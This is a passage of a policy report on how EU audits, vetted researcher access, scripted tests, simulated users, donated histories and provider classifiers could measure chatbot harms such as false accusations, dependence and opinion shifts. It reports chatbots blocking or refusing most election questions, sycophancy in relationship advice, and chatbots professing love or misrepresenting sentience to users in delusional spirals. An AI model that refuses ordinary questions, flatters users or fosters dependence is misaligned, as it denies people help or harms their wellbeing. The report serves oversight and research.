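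Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and some other EU audit rules require it. X may also have had reasons it did not publish. But Albert notes that BDO belonged to an industry group whose guidance made its silence predictable. Article 37 does not require a company to justify replacing its auditor or to ask the Commission first. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation and state-funded auditors as neglected alternatives. State funding would address the problem more directly, because with rotation the company could still choose the next firm.

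### The auditors' defence

EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. In its guidance, the group advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors are also concerned about liability, since an audit firm that approves a company's risk assessment could face legal or professional consequences if the Commission later fines the company for it.

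Auditors also lack settled benchmarks for the risk duties. Two competent firms could look at the same figures for night-time use and disagree about whether the risk was severe. Without guidance from the Commission, an auditor must make a judgement that a court might later reject. This is a good reason for the Commission to set standards, but an auditor can still publish and apply its own.

The argument about open investigations is less convincing. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not examine something, but Holznagel points out that the article contains no exemption for duties under investigation. The platform holds most of the evidence about its design, and the auditor can ask for it. Under the European Commission's rules, outside indications of a problem are also among the grounds for reasonable doubt, which obliges the auditor to run tests. An investigation should therefore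 usually lead to more testing.

Withholding conclusions has already left a gap in the audits' coverage of addictive design. In the first cycle, KPMG gave no conclusion on the main risk duties for TikTok, and EY gave none for Facebook. The Commission therefore had no conclusion on those duties from either audit when it made its preliminary findings against both companies in 2026. If the Commission investigated ChatGPT over dependence, an auditor who followed the guidance would give no conclusion on that risk either.

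### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second cycle, some of which KPMG firms wrote. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

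For individual duties, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures overstate what auditors established, because they leave out the conclusions that auditors withheld. The results for the risk duties include them:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
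| Consider design, algorithms and other factors, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Take effective measures, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most confident about record-keeping, which is the easiest of these duties to check and the least informative about harm. They reported no negative conclusions on recommendation systems, but the relevant provisions concern what companies disclose and whether users can turn off profiling. A company can comply with both and still run a feed that encourages compulsive use.

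Auditors can assess design features when they choose to. KPMG reports that one platform failed its audit on the ban on manipulative interfaces because of infinite scroll and time-limited offers. That ban does not cover search engines, so OpenAI's auditor would have to assess comparable features of ChatGPT under the risk duties.

By 1 December 2026 companies had published only part of the third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a dispute over Pornhub's refusal to introduce age verification across its site. Pornhub argued that age verification would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can evidently dispute a company's reasoning as well as its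 paperwork, but Pornhub has not changed its policy.

Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks this year, so its auditors may have to consider dependence before OpenAI's first audit is due.

### What 2,000 conversations can show

No auditor can read every conversation, so the delegated regulation allows samples. The samples must be representative and take account of changes to the service and, where appropriate, of groups such as minors. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) recommends building audits around content samples chosen for each risk. This could work for chatbot replies that are harmful on their own.

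Suppose that a share *p* of conversations contains a reply urging the user to avoid friends. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation contains no such reply is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* conversations all contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.15%, the results are:

| Conversations read | Chance of seeing at least one case |
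|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 95% |

The exact number for a 95% chance is 1,996, assuming readers recognise every case. If they overlook half, the number doubles.

An auditor who sees one case still cannot tell how common such replies are. If an auditor finds exactly one in 2,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 79,000 and one in 360 (a 95% confidence interval). To estimate a rate of 0.15% to within 0.03 percentage points, the auditor would need about 64,000 conversations. Separate answers for different groups require separate samples. Just to have a 95% chance of seeing a case in any given language at that rate, the auditor would need about 2,000 conversations in that language, or 48,000 across the EU's 24 official languages.

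A targeted sample requires less reading. If 5% of the conversations a filter selects contain such a reply, reading 59 of them gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one. But this sample cannot show how common such replies are across the service, because it excludes the conversations the filter passed over.

Neither kind of sample would detect Case B, because none of the man's conversations contains anything a reader would mark. A random sample is also unlikely to include them. If he has three conversations a day for four months, or about 360, and the service handles 1.2 billion in that time, a random sample of 2,000 has a 0.06% chance of including any of his.

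An auditor looking for dependence has to sample users and follow each one over time. If 0.15% of users are dependent, a sample of 2,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But at three conversations a day, those 2,000 users would produce 720,000 conversations over four months, and the man's failed attempts to cut down do not appear in any of his conversations.

Counting conversations would also misstate the share of users who are dependent. If 0.15% of users are dependent and talk to the chatbot ten times as often as everyone else, they produce about 1.5% of conversations.

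In case C, an auditor who carefully read every conversation might notice that the new model leaves out one side of the question, but might still not learn whether the update changed anyone's mind.

### An audit for dependence and persuasion

The auditor would first have to settle what the audit covers. In X's audit, BDO let X decide which obligations applied and how to interpret them. If OpenAI's auditor did the same, OpenAI could decide that the risk duties cover only answers that use web search, and the audit would leave out ordinary chat. An independent auditor should reach its own view of the scope and explain it, even if the Commission or a court later disagrees.

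The most useful evidence probably already exists inside the company:

| Evidence to request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A register of all experiments on users, including abandoned ones | Whether the company knew that a version or feature increased reliance or shifted opinion |
| Usage trends for individual users over several months, by model version | Whether a small group's use is growing while the average stays flat |
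| Papers and messages behind launch decisions | Whether staff raised concerns, and why managers released the update anyway |
| The company's definition and measurements of dependence | Whether its benchmark could detect case B |
| Its reasons for not assessing an update before launch | Whether it reads "functionality" so narrowly that no new model counts |

Without the register, a company that ran 40 experiments could hand over only the five most reassuring. The delegated regulation requires the company to supply "all present and historical measurements" it uses to monitor compliance. The company might argue that an experiment meant to increase subscriptions does not monitor compliance. The auditor could then rely on its broader right to all data necessary for the audit. If the company has never measured dependence, the auditor should ask how it could have rated that risk.

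The auditor should then test what the documents suggest. It could start by reanalysing the company's experiments from the raw data, which would take little work and would show, for example, whether the company had excluded people who stopped replying.

The auditor could also use simulated users, as Solarova and colleagues propose for social media. A scripted user might return every day for two months with the chatbot's memory switched on, mention friends less and less, and ask for help with ever smaller decisions. The auditor could run the same script on the old and new models and count how often each suggests calling a friend. This would test the chatbot's behaviour, including any that appears only after weeks of use. It would not measure effects on people, such as loneliness, because the users are simulated.

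Measuring the effect requires a randomised comparison. The delegated regulation permits one, since its definition of a test includes "experiments". The auditor would specify the comparison in advance, the company would assign users to the versions, and the auditor would survey them directly so that the company could not choose the questions. Detecting a change in dependence takes far more answers than detecting case C's shift in opinion, because dependence is rare. The auditor would need about 65,000 answers per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.12% from 0.18%.

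The auditor could do most of this without reading private conversations. It could work on the company's premises, take no copies, and begin with usage figures stripped of names. The company's systems could label conversations and pass on only the labels, if the auditor checked how often the labels were wrong. The auditor could ask survey respondents for permission to link their answers to their usage. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the auditor should compare the two groups' usage.

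Where someone has to read transcripts, using a small sample with identifying details removed would limit the intrusion, though a description of a quarrel at work can still identify the people involved. The published report should contain only totals.

### When ChatGPT's first audit could appear

The first audit period starts when the added duties begin to apply, which for ChatGPT is January 2027. The auditor must finish its report within a year of that date, so by about January 2028. OpenAI then has one month to reply to any recommendations and, according to EUR-Lex, three months to publish. The public should therefore see the audit by April 2028.

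Earlier cases fit this timetable, though OpenAI is free to publish sooner. The Commission designated X on 25 April 2023, and the deadline for the first reports fell 19 months later. Temu, designated on 31 May 2024, had not published an audit when KPMG compiled its comparison in December 2025, just under 19 months later.

A serious test of dependence would have to begin long before the deadline. If the auditor follows users for six months and needs three more to analyse the results and write the report, the comparison must start by April 2027. OpenAI would have to choose an auditor and agree to the experiment before then. Even so, if an update in March 2027 shifted opinion as in case C, the public might not read about it for 13 months.

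## Researcher data access and testing from outside

Companies hire their own auditors, and the audit report on ChatGPT may not be public until 2028. Independent researchers can start sooner and choose their own questions. Article 40 of the DSA lets them request data from very large services, and this will include ChatGPT from January 2027. They also don't need a company's approval to send its chatbot scripted questions, simulate users, or ask real users for their conversations.

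### Two routes to a company's data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that both universities and non-profit organisations qualify. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need to study systemic risks.

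Article 40(4) covers internal data and is open only to vetted researchers. They must meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A regulator decides on their applications. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) on data access, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an EU portal. They describe the data they want, why the project needs it and how they will protect it.
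2. They can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. The company's home regulator always makes the decision. For ChatGPT, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The regulator has 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons, to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or explain its refusal to the researchers.
4. The company can ask for changes, for example because it does not hold the data. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The company can also propose mediation, which does not bind the regulator.
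5. The researchers receive the data or analyse it in a secure processing environment, from which they cannot take a copy.

Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the maximum wait at 175 working days, or close to nine months. An application in early January 2027 could produce ChatGPT data by the autumn if the regulator keeps to the timetable. A company that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may also appeal under Irish law, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

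### Experience so far

Researchers' access to public data has depended heavily on the company. Snurblog, a blog on internet research, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The European Commission has since fined X, partly over researchers' access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists X's slow reviews, tight quotas and ban on scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Under the decision, a company cannot ban scraping by contract. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that companies also cannot reject researchers merely because they don't belong to an institution or live outside the EU.

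Internal data has been much harder to get. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly about social media (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, still no application had been approved, according to a report of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

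Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for access, which fits Weller's account better. AlgorithmWatch had first asked for internal data in February 2024, to study chatbots before the European elections. The rules it needed took effect 20 months later, long after the vote.

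In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how the Irish regulator rejected their team's application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February. The application failed five of seven criteria, including data security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data. The team could not even prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision.

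Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves, because they treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large university can do that, but a small charity studying dependence probably can't.

### Public data on a private service

Even a generous company could provide little about private conversations under Article 40(12). ChatGPT's public material consists mainly of custom GPTs and shared conversations. The data would not include the accusation in case A, the man's four months in case B or the shift in opinion in case C.

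Only the user and the provider can see an existing ChatGPT conversation, so the case for treating it as public data is weak. Researchers have a stronger case for the answers to their own questions, since anyone can ask ChatGPT the same thing. If regulators accepted that argument, the ruling against bans on scraping could protect people who test ChatGPT with automated questions, but nobody has yet tried this. Bruns reports that companies and researchers already disagree about which data is public.

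### What vetted researchers could request from OpenAI

The delegated regulation gives examples of internal data that researchers can request, including individual users' engagement histories, the results of experiments on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. The wording reflects social media, but a chatbot provider holds similar data.

Usage trends would be the least intrusive data to share. Researchers could ask for the number of users whose night-time use had risen for three months in a row, broken down by age group and model version. This would show whether more users were following the same pattern as the man in case B, but not whether they had lost touch with friends.

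Experiment results would help most with case C, but Article 40 gives researchers access only to data the company already has. If OpenAI had compared two versions of its model by subscription renewals and never asked users about their opinions, the researchers would learn about renewals but not opinions. Vetted researchers cannot order an experiment, whereas auditors can run their own tests inside the company.

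Transcripts would be most useful for case A. Searching them for the head teacher's name could show how many users received the accusation, how it was worded, and whether it returned after a fix. A regulator might refuse a study of one person because her case is not a systemic risk. A study of false accusations against thousands of private individuals would have a better chance of approval, since Article 34 covers harm to fundamental rights.

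To request any of this data, researchers have to know that it exists. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may also request data that the catalogues do not list, but they are in effect guessing that it exists.

Companies may also dispute what counts as data. According to a summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and platforms favour aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such datasets would be adequate for many questions about case C but a poor source for case B, because an average can hide rising use in a small group.

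### The privacy objection

Users expect their conversations to stay private, and giving one to a researcher breaks that expectation even if the researcher is careful. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study that collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers, uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. If a user typed a message to get help with a panic attack, passing it to a university would not fit those norms.

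EU law does not require users' consent for researchers to access their data. The delegated regulation treats the company's disclosure as a legal obligation under the GDPR, and researchers can rely on the public interest or their legitimate interests. Sensitive data, such as health information, needs a further legal basis. Even when access is lawful, users may reasonably feel betrayed, and so may the friends they write about.

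Removing names is not enough to make a transcript anonymous. Suppose a transcript shows that its writer lives in a town of 30,000 adults, teaches chemistry and has twins. If one adult in 1,000 teaches chemistry, one in 60 has twins, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of such people in the town is 0.5, so the transcript probably fits only its writer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) studies this kind of risk using donated ChatGPT histories, with neutral tags in place of names and locations. It checks inferences against the age, gender and country that donors reported.

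Researchers who read transcripts in a secure processing environment cannot take the data away, but they may still recognise someone they know. Regulators should therefore be much more reluctant to grant access to transcripts than to usage trends or experiment results, which can answer most questions about cases B and C without anyone reading a message. Where a study does need the text, asking users for permission first would address much of this privacy concern.

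However, requiring consent makes the sample less representative. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected donated conversations from 237 Character.AI users and compared these donors with participants who declined. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the chatbot for longer and told it more about themselves. People with more intense interactions or higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers corrected statistically for the differences they measured.

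### Advertisements and "context hints"

Article 39 gives researchers another source of data, which they can use without applying for access. Very large services must publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they show and keep each ad there for a year after it last appears. For ads aimed at "particular groups of recipients", the archive must list the main targeting criteria.

On 24 August 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to users of the free and low-cost versions in 31 markets. The ads appear below the answers and relate to the conversation's topic. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reports that the ad business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days.

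Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe "the conversations, topics, or keywords where their products may be relevant". Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each ad, which would show whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about health symptoms or relationship problems. She expects OpenAI to object that Article 39 refers to groups of people, whereas hints describe conversations.

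The objection has some force, since newspapers have long placed ads beside relevant articles without selecting individual readers. But a chatbot conversation is often about the user's own life. With a hint such as "can't sleep, worried about money", an advertiser selects people who are sleepless and worried, at the moment they say so. It would be odd to make advertisers disclose that they sought users aged 18 to 25 but not users in distress.

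The European Commission can settle the question by issuing guidelines. In November the European Board for Digital Services (2026) welcomed the Commission's commitment to draft guidelines on Article 39. The Board discussed them in connection with scams, and it is unclear whether they will cover context hints.

Publishing the hints would not fully show how commercial persuasion works. OpenAI says on its help page that its system also considers the context and intent of the conversation and, if users allow personalisation, signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. An ad could therefore reach a vulnerable user even if no hint mentions vulnerability. According to *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, OpenAI does not let advertisers see conversations, so they may not know that the user is vulnerable either.

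The archive contains the ads but not the answers above them, so researchers would have to test the model to find out whether its advice had begun to favour advertisers.

### Scripted questions

The simplest outside test is to send a chatbot prepared questions and record the answers. Stanusch and colleagues did this with election questions in 2024. They used software to send the questions to Copilot and typed them by hand for ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini refused to answer 98% of the time. ChatGPT rarely refused, and it wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

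The researchers also changed individual keywords in their questions to see what triggered Copilot's filter. Across five languages, the filter blocked 71.8% of questions with keywords about the EU elections and 91% of those with keywords about the US elections. In Dutch, the figures were 39% and 74%. Because the rest of each question stayed the same, the researchers could attribute differences in blocking to the keywords without seeing Microsoft's code.

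This method suits case A because researchers can easily use software to ask the hundreds of questions needed to find a rare accusation. They can also vary the wording and repeat the test after the provider announces a fix. The method cannot show how many people have read or believed the accusation.

For case C, a tester could put the same contested question to the old and new models. If the share of answers favouring one side rose from 50% to 60%, about 390 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. But the test has to begin while the old model is still available, and it would not show whether users' opinions had changed.

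Outside testers often cannot explain what they find. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily obtained AI Overviews about the German government, and some named Olaf Scholz as chancellor although he had left office. Such overviews later became rarer. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google had responded to a complaint or changed the product for another reason.

A new test account also has no history, so its answers may differ from those a long-standing user gets. Tests through a provider's developer interface have a similar problem, because the public app may add its own instructions, filters and memory. Testing Case B requires a longer conversation.

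### Simulated users

A researcher can test a chatbot by having another language model play a user over many turns of conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives each simulated user a psychological vulnerability and a reason for talking. It rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 on several risks, such as reinforcing distorted beliefs and encouraging or allowing unhealthy emotional dependence.

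Researchers sometimes decide in advance that a simulated user will get worse. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), researchers built 2,160 scenarios and generated three to five user messages for each clinical stage of a problem. In one, a young child starts using a chatbot for comfort at bedtime and ends up crying and shaking when the conversation stops. This is a reasonable test of how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, but it provides no evidence that the chatbot makes anyone worse, because the researchers wrote the child's decline into the scenario.

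*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated users whose messages depend on the chatbot's replies, though the objectives set at given points in the conversation are the same for every chatbot. The simulated users write short messages, reveal information gradually and make typing errors. Five of the project's own experts rated how realistic these users seemed, without knowing which chatbot was in the conversation. Outside experts, or people who have been dependent on a chatbot, would have provided a stronger check.

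A simulated user modelled on the man in case B would need to be much less dramatic than the crying child. He might ask about dinner, then a quarrel, then an invitation, and never mention distress. Outside testers, like auditors, could then use this simulated user to compare successive models.

Prolonged use is harder to simulate. Four stages of three to five messages each produce 12 to 20 user messages, while the man has about 360 conversations. Even a simulated user that ran for all 360 would not actually lose sleep or neglect friends.

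### Donated histories

Users can give researchers the real conversations that outsiders lack. The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to a copy of their personal data, which they can then share. This right applies to services of any size, so it is especially useful for studying companion chatbots that are too small for Article 40 to cover.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their ChatGPT histories in this way, donated them and answered a survey. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses the same collection and reports that an export contains the messages, when each was written, which model replied and which answers the user rated. A researcher can therefore follow one person over time and see when the model changed.

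*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, held between December 2022 and February 2026. The conversations average 162 per user and cover models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family. The researchers recruited and paid participants through an online work platform and describe them as a convenience sample, so the results may not apply to users in general.

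In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 Indian participants gave researchers their Google and YouTube search histories and a record of the videos they had watched, along with their chatbot data. Such histories could show whether a person's other online activities shrank as their chatbot use grew, but researchers would need a survey to learn about life offline.

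Donation with repeated surveys is probably the best outside method for case B, but only if people like the man take part. If 0.15% of users were dependent, a random group of 300 would have a 36% chance of including at least one dependent user. Researchers can recruit heavy users instead, but then they can't estimate prevalence. A man who has told nobody about his reliance may also not want to hand over four months of evidence of it.

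Donation would almost never uncover case A. If 50 of the 185.6 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function had read the accusation, a random sample of 1,252 users would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including any of them. For case C, researchers could compare how old and new models answered donors' real questions, but a donor's questions may change at the same time as the model.

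Consent also has to cover what happens to the data after donation. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, participants learned before donating that a risk of exposure would remain and that the researchers could not delete a history later. The researchers had deliberately kept no link between names and histories, which protected participants from identification but made it impossible to find and remove a particular person's data.

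| Source of evidence | Case A: false accusation | Case B: four months of reliance | Case C: shift after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | How many stored transcripts contain it | Usage trends, and surveys if the company has them | Results of experiments the company has run |
| Scripted questions | How often it appears, and whether a fix works | Almost nothing | Whether the answers changed |
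| Simulated users | Whether the model repeats it under follow-up questions | Whether the chatbot encourages reliance | Whether a slant grows during a conversation |
| Donated histories | Almost nothing, unless a donor asked about her | Growth in one person's use, plus survey answers | Answers to real questions under each version |

Researchers can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining methods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed their delusions. Every participant had encountered a chatbot that professed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such behaviour were twice as long as those without it. The behaviour may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have created more chances for it. Testers could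 use simulated users to check which current models still behave this way, but only a randomised comparison could settle whether the behaviour prolongs real conversations.

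## How providers measure private conversations

A provider can measure things that nobody else can, because it already has the transcripts, can follow an account for months, and decides which version of the model each user gets. Outside researchers have to simulate conversations or ask users to share theirs.

### Studying conversations without reading them

A provider can use a language model to study transcripts so that its staff don't have to read them. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it turns conversations into descriptions of groups:

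1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
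5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
6. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for staff to browse.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Without the separate minimum for accounts, the man in case B could form a group by himself, because he has about 360 conversations.

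Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented transcripts, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. However, the privacy protection is supported only by tests like these and has no mathematical guarantee. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so providers can't reasonably cite cost as a reason not to do it.

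The protections also hide some harms. If 50 users read the false accusation in case A, Clio might place their conversations in a large group about schools. If it formed a group about the head teacher instead, the last check should delete any summary that identified her.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum sizes or the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. One search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they revealed a co-ordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Case B would still be hard to find this way, because sorting by topic would scatter the man's conversations among meals, work and friends.

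### What Anthropic found

Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional and 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. These figures describe what people talked about but don't measure whether the conversations harmed them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring harm. They ran Clio and a set of classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions, and rated each risk from "none" to "severe".

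A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a minimum, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report what happened next.

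The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier can pass it while rating "mild" cases "moderate", which inflates the published rate.

The study also covered reliance. In some severe examples, users asked whether to shower or eat first, in conversations of 40 to 300 or more exchanges. The man in case B asks for similar help but spreads his questions over months. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing one conversation at a time, so their method would probably miss him.

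A provider can use such measurements to change the model. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in a sample of conversations from March and April 2026 where users sought personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. The study did not measure how users fared.

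Surveys can supply the missing information about users. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This association doesn't establish causation, since people who already feel well may use AI more deliberately.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

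In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or emotional reliance. The company says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it wrote detailed definitions of the conversations that concerned it, asked outside mental health experts to review the definitions, and used an automated system to find matching conversations. The last column is based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly users in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

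| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change. Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies in these conversations were desirable. OpenAI gives no agreement figure for judging whether a user is emotionally reliant.

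The measured rate of a problem depends heavily on whether one counts messages or whole conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined conversations with AI companions and found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63% of the 114 transcripts that were not roleplay, but in only 9.8% of users' messages in the full collection. Providers and critics could therefore each report the figure that suits their case.

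A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same 0.15% of users show signs of attachment every week, they may be a small group with a lasting problem. If the signs appear in different people each week, the share over a year would be 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), and most of those people may have had only one bad week. Dependence as defined here is closer to the first pattern, so to measure it OpenAI would have to report how many people it flagged repeatedly.

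OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. It gave no starting rate, so the share of such replies could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. OpenAI does not appear to have updated its prevalence estimates since. Its 2026 announcements describe new tests and safeguards, including simulations of long conversations about mental health.

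### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 0.15% of a million users are emotionally reliant. A classifier with 90% sensitivity, which transparency reports call recall, flags 90% of these users. If its specificity is 99%, it leaves 99% of the other users unflagged.

| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
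| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, about 12%, are correct. The classifier rarely misclassifies any one person, but so many people are unaffected that its false alarms far outnumber the real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

The provider can still estimate how many people are reliant, because it can subtract the false alarms it expects:

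prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%, which is the true rate.

The correction works only if the provider knows the classifier's error rates very precisely. The same number of alarms would imply a prevalence of 0.04% if the specificity were 98.9%, and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore make the problem look a quarter as large or nearly twice as large as it is.

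A better method is to have experts check a sample of flagged users. If they examined 2,000 and found 238 real cases, the provider could estimate the prevalence at between 0.13% and 0.17%, assuming the sensitivity is 90%. Sensitivity is harder to check because missed cases are rare. An expert would have to examine about 6,600 unflagged users to find one.

The same classifier is poorly suited to decisions about individuals. With 800 million weekly users, it would produce about nine million alarms a week, eight million of them false. A false alarm does little damage if it only prompts the model to suggest a break, but far more if it leads the provider to close the account or alert a relative.

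Requiring a second alarm would reduce false alarms if the errors were independent. Of the 11,335 flagged users, a second test with the same accuracy would flag 1,215 reliant users and about 100 others, so 92% of the users flagged twice would be reliant. In practice, the errors are likely to repeat. For example, a novelist who writes love letters for her characters may look reliant every week.

### Comparing two versions of a model

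Sharma and colleagues also analysed conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. But the people giving feedback may have changed, or grown more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

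A provider could measure how different versions of a chatbot affect users' beliefs, well-being or use of time by randomly assigning users to a version, keeping them on it for several weeks and then surveying them. The provider should also survey people who have stopped using the chatbot, because their assigned version may be the reason they left.

For case C, the figure of about 4,350 answers per version comes from this formula:

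*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.03²

The first two numbers come from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The next part measures how much answers vary within each group, and the last is the square of the difference. If one in 20 users replies, the provider must invite about 87,000 users per version.

Asking for opinions both before and after the comparison reduces the number of people needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 1,600 people per group would be enough. But the first survey might make users think harder about the issue or notice that the model favours one side.

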